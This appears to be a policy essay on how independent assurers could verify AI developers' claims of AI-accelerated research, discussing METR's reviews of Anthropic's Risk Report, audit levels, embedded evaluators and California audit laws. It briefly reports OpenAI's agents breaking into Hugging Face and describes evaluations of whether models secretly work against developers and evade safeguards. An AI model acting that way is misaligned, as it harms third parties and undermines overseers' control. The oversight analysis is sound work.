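Accountants would reply that auditors routinely give positive opinions on amounts that can't be observed directly. A company's accounts may include the value of a building it has no plans to sell, or pensions it will pay for decades. The auditor's opinion covers whether the company used an appropriate method, sound data and supportable assumptions, and disclosed the uncertainty. An assurer could give the same kind of opinion on an estimated speedup.

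The reply works for the method and the data but is weaker for the assumptions. Pension payments eventually show whether a company's assumptions were too low, and auditors can learn from any error. Without trials, an assurer of speedups would never get this feedback and could approve the same biased method every year.

The disclosed uncertainty also has to cover more than sampling error. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which is outside the published interval. METR was comparing two periods it could observe. Estimating a hypothetical year without AI involves more choices, so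 a developer that discloses only the statistical interval will usually make its speedup look more certain than it is.

Splitting the conclusion, as ISAE 3400 does for forecasts, is probably the most defensible option. The assurer could give a positive opinion that the 60 projects took 30,000 hours, that the developer left out no projects, and that it calculated the 1.4 speedup according to its criteria. The assurer could then give a limited conclusion on whether the assumptions provide a reasonable basis for the range of 1.1 to 1.9. A developer with a well-run trial might earn a positive opinion on the assumptions too, at least for the kinds of tasks in the trial. If the 42,000 hours came only from a quick staff poll, the assurer should disclaim a conclusion on the speedup and offer assurance only on the 30,000 hours.

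A split conclusion could still leave a safety decision unresolved. If the developer must take precautions at a speedup of 1.5, the range of 1.1 to 1.9 doesn't settle whether it must act, and checking the timesheets more carefully won't narrow that range. The developer's policy should therefore specify in advance which end of the range to compare with the 1.5 threshold.

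## METR's review of Anthropic's case on automated research

On May 8, 2026, METR published a review of one section of an Anthropic report on catastrophic risks from its AI models. In that section, Anthropic argued that its best model was far from able to automate research. The claim did not include a speedup multiple, such as 1.4, for METR to test. But Anthropic had an interest in the claim, which rested on its own definition and its staff's opinions. METR had to judge the claim under those conditions, as an assurer of a speedup figure probably would.

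### Anthropic's claim and the evidence for it

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains why automated research could be dangerous. A country or group that used AI to pull far ahead in technology could upset the balance of power, and models with dangerous goals could do great harm if they carried out most research themselves. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe "very low", arguing that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not fully automate research in key fields and was not very close to doing so. It used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields because AI research was the field it understood best.

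Several tests that might have supported Anthropic's case were no longer useful. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research tests. On another set, it scored 0.613. A score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and estimated, with low confidence, that the pace had been fairly steady for about a year.

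That left a survey of 16 technical staff as the main evidence. Anthropic asked them whether better tooling had more than a 50% chance of turning Opus 4.6 into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought so. Staff said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities.

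The same staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice the output. A tool can double people's output without replacing any of them, so these estimates don't contradict the staff's answers about whether the model could replace a researcher. They do suggest that the replacement question was too narrow for judging how much AI was speeding up research.

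### The records METR saw

The review began on March 6, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public document. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the document contained the survey questions, details of Anthropic's follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring research acceleration. METR could ask Anthropic staff questions in a shared Slack channel. In correspondence, Anthropic also provided an analysis of how its staff used Opus 4.6, some benchmark index results, and examples of mistakes the model makes.

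METR had more material from an earlier review, which covered Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. The material included answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report.

METR's list of evidence doesn't include the 16 individual survey responses or any interviews with the respondents, and METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. By contrast, METR interviewed key employees for its October 2025 review of a pilot report on sabotage.

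METR found that the published summaries of the survey and the monitoring generally matched what Anthropic had sent it. The match is useful but limited evidence, because Anthropic produced both the summaries and the material METR compared them with. An assurer giving reasonable assurance would have wanted to read the original responses and the follow-up messages, and to talk to at least some of the respondents.

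METR also did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep some of its evidence out of the public report. It did not look deeply into whether AI research is a good proxy for other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

### Problems with the survey

The lowest answer available to the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a researcher who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Anthropic could have reported the same result if all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, which few people would call very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting staff enter any percentage.

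METR also thought the survey's wording could lead staff to understate what the model could do. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in ASL-4", a stricter level of safeguards under Anthropic's policy. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR didn't object to staff knowing the survey's purpose.

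Five of the 16 respondents had initially chosen something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic had disclosed this in the Opus 4.6 system card, but the Risk Report's table gives only the final result. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it noted that employees might find it harder to give an unwelcome answer in conversation than in a survey.

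Even without any pressure, following up only with these five could bias the result. Suppose two of the other eleven had also misread the question and imagined a harder threshold than Anthropic meant. Their answers would have stayed in the "unlikely" column because nobody followed up with them. Checking only the answers that imply high risk can lower their number but never raise it. For the same reason, an assurer re-rating work labelled "AI leads" has to sample the unlabelled work too.

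One of the five never gave a direct answer, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR considered this a significant problem and suggested reporting that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. Anthropic had claimed that *none* of the participants thought the model met the threshold, so even one unknown answer in sixteen left that claim unsupported.

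METR treated the small sample as a minor issue. If a tenth of Anthropic's technical staff had thought the model met the threshold, a random group of 16 would still have had about a 19% chance of including none of them. A larger survey would reduce that chance, but it wouldn't make each person's judgment more accurate. METR's own productivity trials had made it sceptical that staff can estimate how much AI affects their work, and it especially doubted that they could predict the best performance anyone might get from a model they had barely used.

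Most of these flaws would make the model look less capable than it was, which is the kind of error an assurer should worry about when a company claims that automation is low.

### Agreement with the conclusion but not the case

METR graded Anthropic's reasoning separately from its claims. An issue was "significant" if it created meaningful uncertainty and "critical" if it made METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion. METR found no critical issues. These are its grades for five of the claims, in the updated version of the review:

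| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |
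| If Anthropic becomes less sure of the model's limits, its Risk Reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Agrees |

METR was uncertain about the second claim because AI could accelerate research dramatically before fully automating it. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only set the direction, progress might be far faster. Anthropic's argument ruled out full automation but did not address this possibility.

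METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Additional information from Anthropic helped but was not enough, so METR also relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 substantially automating a dangerous field of research.

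Assurers may also use later events to test an estimate, but Anthropic could not use those events in February, when it had to decide how risky the model was. The lack of public reports is also weaker evidence about what was happening inside Anthropic, because an acceleration of AI research would probably show up there first and outsiders would be slow to hear of it.

Beyond the survey, METR mainly recommended tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on different inputs to research. These measures could show research speeding up while people were still doing much of the work, unlike a survey about replacing researchers.

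### Two versions and a right of veto

METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on March 25 and a draft of the review on April 14. On April 27, it delivered an original version, which covered the Risk Report as it stood that day, and an updated version, which accounted for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

The updated version dropped two issues. The first was the missing survey answer. The second was that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, but the Risk Report left out the word "modest". This slightly overstated the result, because a model that can't replace a researcher after modest improvements might still do so after large ones.

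METR advises readers to use the original version of its review. This seems right, because the updated version assesses corrections that Anthropic had not yet published. Publishing both versions also lets readers see which errors METR found, which is seldom possible in ordinary assurance.

Under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic made no redactions. It also had a general right to veto publication. METR said this was because the review process was still a pilot, and it hoped to remove the veto in future. Anthropic let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it had never appeared, but they wouldn't have learned what METR had found.

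### Comparing the review with an assurance engagement

The review had some version of all five elements of an assurance engagement, but most of them had gaps.

| Element | In METR's review | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Three parties | Anthropic made the claim, METR examined it, and outside readers received the result | Anthropic could stop publication |
| Subject matter | Whether Opus 4.6 could automate research | Nobody has an established way to measure this |
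| Criteria | A "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher | Anthropic wrote the definition, and gave no probability for "very low" |
| Evidence | Survey questions, summaries, correspondence and METR's own tests | No individual survey responses or interviews with respondents |
| Written report | A public review with itemised, graded findings | No stated level of assurance |

An assurer would have had the most trouble with the criteria, which probably fail the reliability test. Anthropic explained the five unexpected answers partly by saying that respondents had been thinking of another threshold. If so, a substantial share of the people who applied the definition may have misunderstood it. An assurer would have asked Anthropic to rewrite the question and rerun the survey, and would have had to decline the engagement if Anthropic refused.

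METR's verdict most resembles a qualified conclusion, and the depth of its work was closer to limited assurance, since it relied heavily on documents and answers supplied by Anthropic. The match is inexact because the type of conclusion depends on what is being judged. An assurer judging the claim itself can give a clean conclusion despite inadequate evidence from the company, if it obtains enough from other sources. But if Anthropic had claimed that its report *established* that the risk was very low, METR's findings would have supported an adverse conclusion. Anyone commissioning a similar review should therefore specify whether the reviewer is judging the claim or the company's argument for it.

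METR called its work an external review rather than an audit. It had earlier asked people not to call its early work on GPT-4 and Claude audits, because it had lacked the necessary access and had no right or responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies. Disclosure was clearly better in the 2026 review, even with the veto.

### Later reviews

Anthropic's next Risk Report, a 186-page document published in August, rated the risk from automated research "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company seemed less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests had stopped being informative.

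METR first reviewed a different section of that report, on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic again had a right of veto and again redacted nothing.

METR had far more access for its two November 5 publications on automated research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. According to thezvi, METR staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, headcount,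 staff surveys by team and spending on AI agents.

In assurance terms, this was closer to a direct engagement, because METR did much of the measuring itself instead of checking a figure Anthropic had published. METR still relied on two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did analysis and gave feedback on its work. It probably needed their knowledge, but an assurer would have to retest any analysis they supplied.

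METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae, it guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the speedup from AI would be 2/1.2, or about 1.7, relative to the AI tools of the earlier period. The speedup from AI would be about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range for the overall acceleration (1.3) and about 2.1 at the high end (3).

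The assessment also let outsiders compare METR's figure with the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. The estimate rose to 1.9 when METR included unreleased models, but fell to 1.4 with models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. In the first case, some of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

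Readers can't examine most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions.

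Confidential evidence is normal in assurance. Financial auditors don't publish their clients' invoices, but readers have some reason to trust an audit because auditors follow professional standards and, in many countries, regulators inspect their files. Readers of METR's assessment have to rely more on METR's judgment, and METR's staff didn't fully agree with each other, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

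METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the second November publication, was the direct successor to the May review, and its verdict was again split. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement mattered more for Anthropic's safety policy than the agreement on risk.

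METR does other work with developers that could be mistaken, from its title, for a similar review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it concerns the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. METR's *Featured Research* also lists evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Such evaluations can help an assurer judge what a model can do, but they can't establish how much of a company's research it does. None of this work checked OpenAI's September claim that it had built an automated research intern.

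## Who appoints, pays and gives access to the assurer

METR could examine Anthropic's research only because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic decided what METR saw and how much of the evidence it could publish. In ordinary assurance, the company also chooses its own assurer, but professional rules, inspections and the threat of lawsuits constrain both sides. Few of these constraints apply to AI evaluators. The contract for each engagement therefore has to specify who selects the assurer, who pays, which records and staff the assurer can have access to, who can stop publication, and who is responsible for a false report.

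### Selecting an independent assurer

When a company wants its sustainability figures assured, management usually asks several firms for proposals and picks one. The international ethics code bars that firm from owning shares in the client, accepting a fee that depends on the conclusion, or checking figures it helped to prepare. For some engagements, a colleague from outside the team must review the main judgments before the firm signs the report.

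US law requires independent directors, rather than management, to choose a listed company's financial auditor. An AI developer could voluntarily have its independent directors choose who checks a speedup figure. The research managers whose work the figure describes would then have no say in the choice.

Independence also depends on how much of an assurer's income comes from one client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites a typical warning level of 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. A firm with equal fees from every client would need at least seven clients to stay within 15% and ten to stay within 10%. Few evaluators could find that many among the companies building the most advanced models, so the paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit or evaluators could also work for other kinds of clients.

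Consulting for the same client makes the problem worse. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing $52 million in fees if it upset Enron's management. An evaluator that helped a developer design its speedup measure and then checked the result would have a similar conflict of interest.

Very strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude everyone qualified to do the work, because many AI experts used to work for the developers and still own shares they can't easily sell. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from holding shares in the audited company but let other specialists take part if they disclose their holdings.

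Developers can also influence who does the work after they have chosen a firm. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve or reject each member of its outside assessors' teams. A company has good reasons to screen people who will see secret code, but it could use the same power to exclude someone known for asking awkward questions. A contract could allow objections only on security or conflict-of-interest grounds and let the assurer report how many people the company rejected.

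### The four AI Assurance Levels

Under the international standards, management agrees to give the assurer all relevant information and access to staff. AI developers have generally offered much less. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much the assurer's access limits its conclusion.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | Confidence in the conclusion | Rough cost |
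|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from the outside; a few internal documents; key staff | No glaring problems found, but the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of training logs; compute and decision records; staff in several departments | Based mainly on direct evidence, assuming the company isn't deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
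| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any model, system, process or decision; all relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Highly likely to be true, unless the deception is very sophisticated | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

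The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, it described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible, but said that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Its many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work, so some contributors would gain from greater demand for it.

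AAL-1 is the closest match to limited assurance. The paper's sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that the auditor "found no evidence" of a particular danger in three weeks of testing, which resembles the limited-assurance wording "nothing has come to our attention". AAL-3 is nearer to reasonable assurance in the confidence it offers, because both aim for a conclusion that is very probably right but not certain. AAL-2 falls somewhere between them. Its label, "moderate", is unfortunate because sustainability assurers have used that word for work that was often no deeper than limited assurance.

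The match is loose because limited and reasonable assurance describe only how thoroughly an assurer has checked one statement, however narrow, while an AAL also reflects how much of the company the auditor has examined. After a few months with the timesheets, an assurer could give reasonable assurance that 60 research projects took 30,000 hours, but AAL-3 would require access to everything.

Checking a speedup figure requires parts of several levels. AAL-2 provides the compute records an assurer would use to separate the effect of AI from the effect of more computing power. But an AAL-2 auditor can't be expected to discover a training run the company hasn't disclosed. METR's figure for Anthropic's acceleration was 1.9, higher than the 1.7 in one of Anthropic's system cards because METR included unreleased models. A developer that hid a few models could therefore lower its figure noticeably.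 Ruling this out would require something like AAL-3's complete record of compute use.

These levels are also meant for claims about safety and security, and research speed isn't one of the four kinds of risk that auditors would cover under the paper's proposal. Audits could still cover it indirectly, because auditors would check whether a company follows its own safety policy. If that policy requires precautions once AI doubles the pace of progress, an auditor would have to examine the speedup to check compliance.

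### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access" to internal systems. Evaluators with such access could watch how staff use AI from week to week, and would depend less on records the company selected.

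Anthropic's first evaluators come from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to CNBC (2026), they will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic was also discussing pilots of "elements" of the idea with METR and other nonprofits. Anthropic has separately said that embedded evaluators should monitor metrics such as its automation index, but Faculty's announced tasks don't include monitoring these metrics.

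METR's November assessment of Anthropic's acceleration did not result from the pledge. METR had started the work on August 12, a month before Amodei made the pledge, according to Infobae. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, also called the work separate from the embedded-evaluator commitment. METR had unusually good access, but less than an employee would have. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

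OpenAI named its first four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will assess alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
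- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Goodfire will also publish findings, but its main audience is the company, so its work is closer to consulting than to assurance. None of the four is tasked with measuring how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research or checking OpenAI's claim to have built an automated research intern.

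The terms are also narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Apollo's engagement lasts four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed.

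In reply, OpenAI pointed out that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and said it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they have learned informally. The company says they can also see some of the same source code, training data and monitoring systems as its researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but argues that the company hasn't met Altman's commitment. That seems a fair reading of the published terms. Mother Jones, one of the harsher critics, discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

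Slack access matters for checking a speedup figure because Anthropic builds its automation index partly from Slack messages. An assurer who couldn't read them couldn't trace many of the ratings to their source. The assurer should also choose whom to interview from a full staff list. If the company picks the interviewees, it can leave out the team whose agents keep failing, or the one that has automated almost everything.

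### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

Interviews are useful only if employees know what they are allowed to say. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR for that investigation.

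In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job" and that he believed he was really fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In an open letter, the three fired researchers warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

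OpenAI maintains that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the Wall Street Journal, which cited unnamed people who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

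OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator might also share something the company hadn't cleared. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later, which counts against the strongest version of that fear. However, the agreement covers less than METR wanted.

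Employees who don't know what they are allowed to tell an assurer will probably say less. Brundage and colleagues give an example from Boeing, where staff represented the aviation regulator in certifying the company's own aircraft. In internal surveys, 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. An assurer can reduce this fear by agreeing a written rule with the company before the work starts. The rule would allow staff to answer any question within the scope, require the assurer to keep the answers confidential, and forbid the company from punishing an honest answer. If employees still seem afraid, the assurer should treat their answers as weaker evidence.

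### Redactions and the right to publish

A company that buys voluntary assurance can usually withhold an unfavorable report and still publish its figure. It can't change the assurer's conclusion, and where the law requires assurance, it can't withhold the report either. AI developers have sometimes had more control. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's May review, and for the November assessment it could redact any non-public information.

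METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose whether any finding depended significantly on redacted material. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the principles OpenAI set out in September is that it should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a speedup figure, which poses no such danger. A company could also use the time to raise money on the uncorrected number.

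Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in a draft at set points, with their objections on the record. The public would get a redacted report, while the board and sometimes a regulator would get the full one. For a speedup claim, the contract could also let the company redact the methods behind its progress, but not the multiple, its range, the assurer's conclusion or the reasons for any qualification. The contract should also set a publication date, because a company with an unlimited right to delay could block publication.

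### Answering for a false figure

Assurers of sustainability reports who do careless work can lose a lawsuit, their licence or their reputation. The client can sue for breach of contract. Suing is usually harder for other readers, and many assurance reports state that the firm accepts responsibility only to the company. The rules are stricter when an American company sells shares to the public: an accountant or other expert who agrees to be named as having certified part of the offering document can be liable to investors if that part is materially false, unless the expert had investigated it reasonably. A firm asked to assure an AI speedup claim in such a document would probably charge more or refuse.

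Evaluators of AI developers mostly work under private contracts with confidentiality clauses. They could face a claim for revealing too much, but a reader who relied on an overly reassuring report would struggle to get compensation from a small nonprofit. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, and a public body that could inspect their work and revoke their accreditation. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

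A company is responsible for its figure, with or without an assurer. In March 2024, the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. A year later, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed most purchases automatically, when the automation rate was effectively zero and workers overseas completed them by hand.

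Nate allegedly made a claim about the share of purchases it automated. Such a claim is easy to prosecute because someone can look up whether each purchase needed a person. A speedup is an estimate, so a company has more room to argue that it was honestly mistaken. But the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. A developer would be taking a legal risk if it published a staff estimate of a 4-times speedup without disclosing a trial that showed 1.2 times.

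Investor protection law works best against exaggeration. An understated speedup would mainly harm members of the public who lost the benefit of a safety precaution, and they can't sue as shareholders. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, partly fills this gap by forbidding large AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies, and the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

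Penalties complement assurance by making it dangerous to lie to the assurer, whose files may later become evidence. But they come after the harm, and only if somebody discovers the lie. They also don't show whether an honest company's assumptions are too generous.

### Laws and proposals up to December 2026

California's two new laws regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to have an audit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on September 9. From 2029, AB 1405 will require auditors to register with the state before they can sell a "covered AI audit", which Mondaq defines as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The registry is due to open in 2027. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

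Checking a published speedup would usually fall outside that definition, because no reported part of either law requires the figure. An unregistered firm could therefore check it without following AB 1405's independence rules. Checking whether a developer follows the safety framework that SB 53 requires is more likely to be covered, and might include checking a speedup that the framework uses as a trigger.

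SB 813 creates a voluntary, state-approved class of auditor called an independent verification organisation. Its main attraction for developers is that if someone sues them over harm from their model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The law also lets companies reuse suitable existing assurance reports after a check for gaps.

On November 18, a four-person panel appointed by Newsom recommended going much further. Under its proposal, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to cap recursive self-improvement, Random Length News reports. The panel also wants to license auditors and consider having state officials assign them to companies, according to CalMatters. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom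 arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* says part of the aim is to ensure that audits assess risk accurately and aren't just for show.

The compute disclosure is the closest to a measure of research speedup. If a developer disclosed that agents used 30% of its research compute, up from 10% a year earlier, readers would learn that it was relying more on agents, but not whether its research had become faster. A cap on self-improvement would need a fuller measure, and might also give developers a strong reason to report a low figure.

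| Arrangement | Status | Would it reach a speedup figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Faculty engaged; talks with nonprofits | Not in Faculty's announced tasks, but Anthropic plans for evaluators to monitor such metrics |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreements announced in November | No |
| White House accord (September 29) | Voluntary | Only if a company asks its evaluator to check one |
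| AB 1405 | Signed; registration compulsory from 2029 | Only if the figure is part of complying with state law |
| SB 813 | Signed; voluntary | Not by itself |
| California panel's report | Recommendations to legislators | Partly, through compute disclosure and any cap on self-improvement |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Only if its safety criteria include research speed |

The one-page White House accord encourages each company to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would bring independent verification organisations into federal law. Fathom, a policy nonprofit that proposed the idea, helped draft the bill. In Fathom's original framework, the government licenses these organisations to test whether companies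 meet safety criteria.

Making audits compulsory also has a drawback. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. This is a particular danger for a speedup figure, since a developer could comply by having someone check only the arithmetic.

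### Payment by the company, a levy or the state

Anthropic pays Faculty directly, as most companies pay their assurers. It defends this on grounds of urgency but thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Company payment needs no new law or agency, and the company that creates the need for the work pays for it. The drawback is that the assurer will want the company to hire it again. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement with the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

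METR does not charge a fee. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, and announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Evaluators funded by donations still face pressure because they depend on companies for access. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

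Under a levy, every developer would pay into a common fund that hires the assurers. Even a levy of 0.01% on $100 billion of industry revenue would raise $10 million a year, enough for up to ten engagements at the $1 million minimum estimate for AAL-2. But if developers could choose among the assurers the fund was willing to pay, they could still avoid the strict ones. The California panel's proposed surcharge on audit fees would fund a public computing service rather than assurers, and would make each audit slightly more expensive.

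Brundage and colleagues also consider having insurers pay the assurer, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. This arrangement is better suited to risks that lead to claims, such as cyberattacks, than to research speed, which no insurance policy covers directly.

State assignment addresses who chooses the assurer as well as who pays. The best evidence for it comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. The others were randomly assigned auditors who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew their measurements might be repeated. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited later polluted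 less.

The experiment simultaneously changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked, so it can't show which change mattered most. The checking would be the hardest part to copy for AI speedup claims, because inspectors in Gujarat could return to a chimney and measure it again, but nobody can measure what a developer would have achieved without AI. The nearest substitute would be for a second team to repeat the analysis from the same records without seeing the first team's answer.

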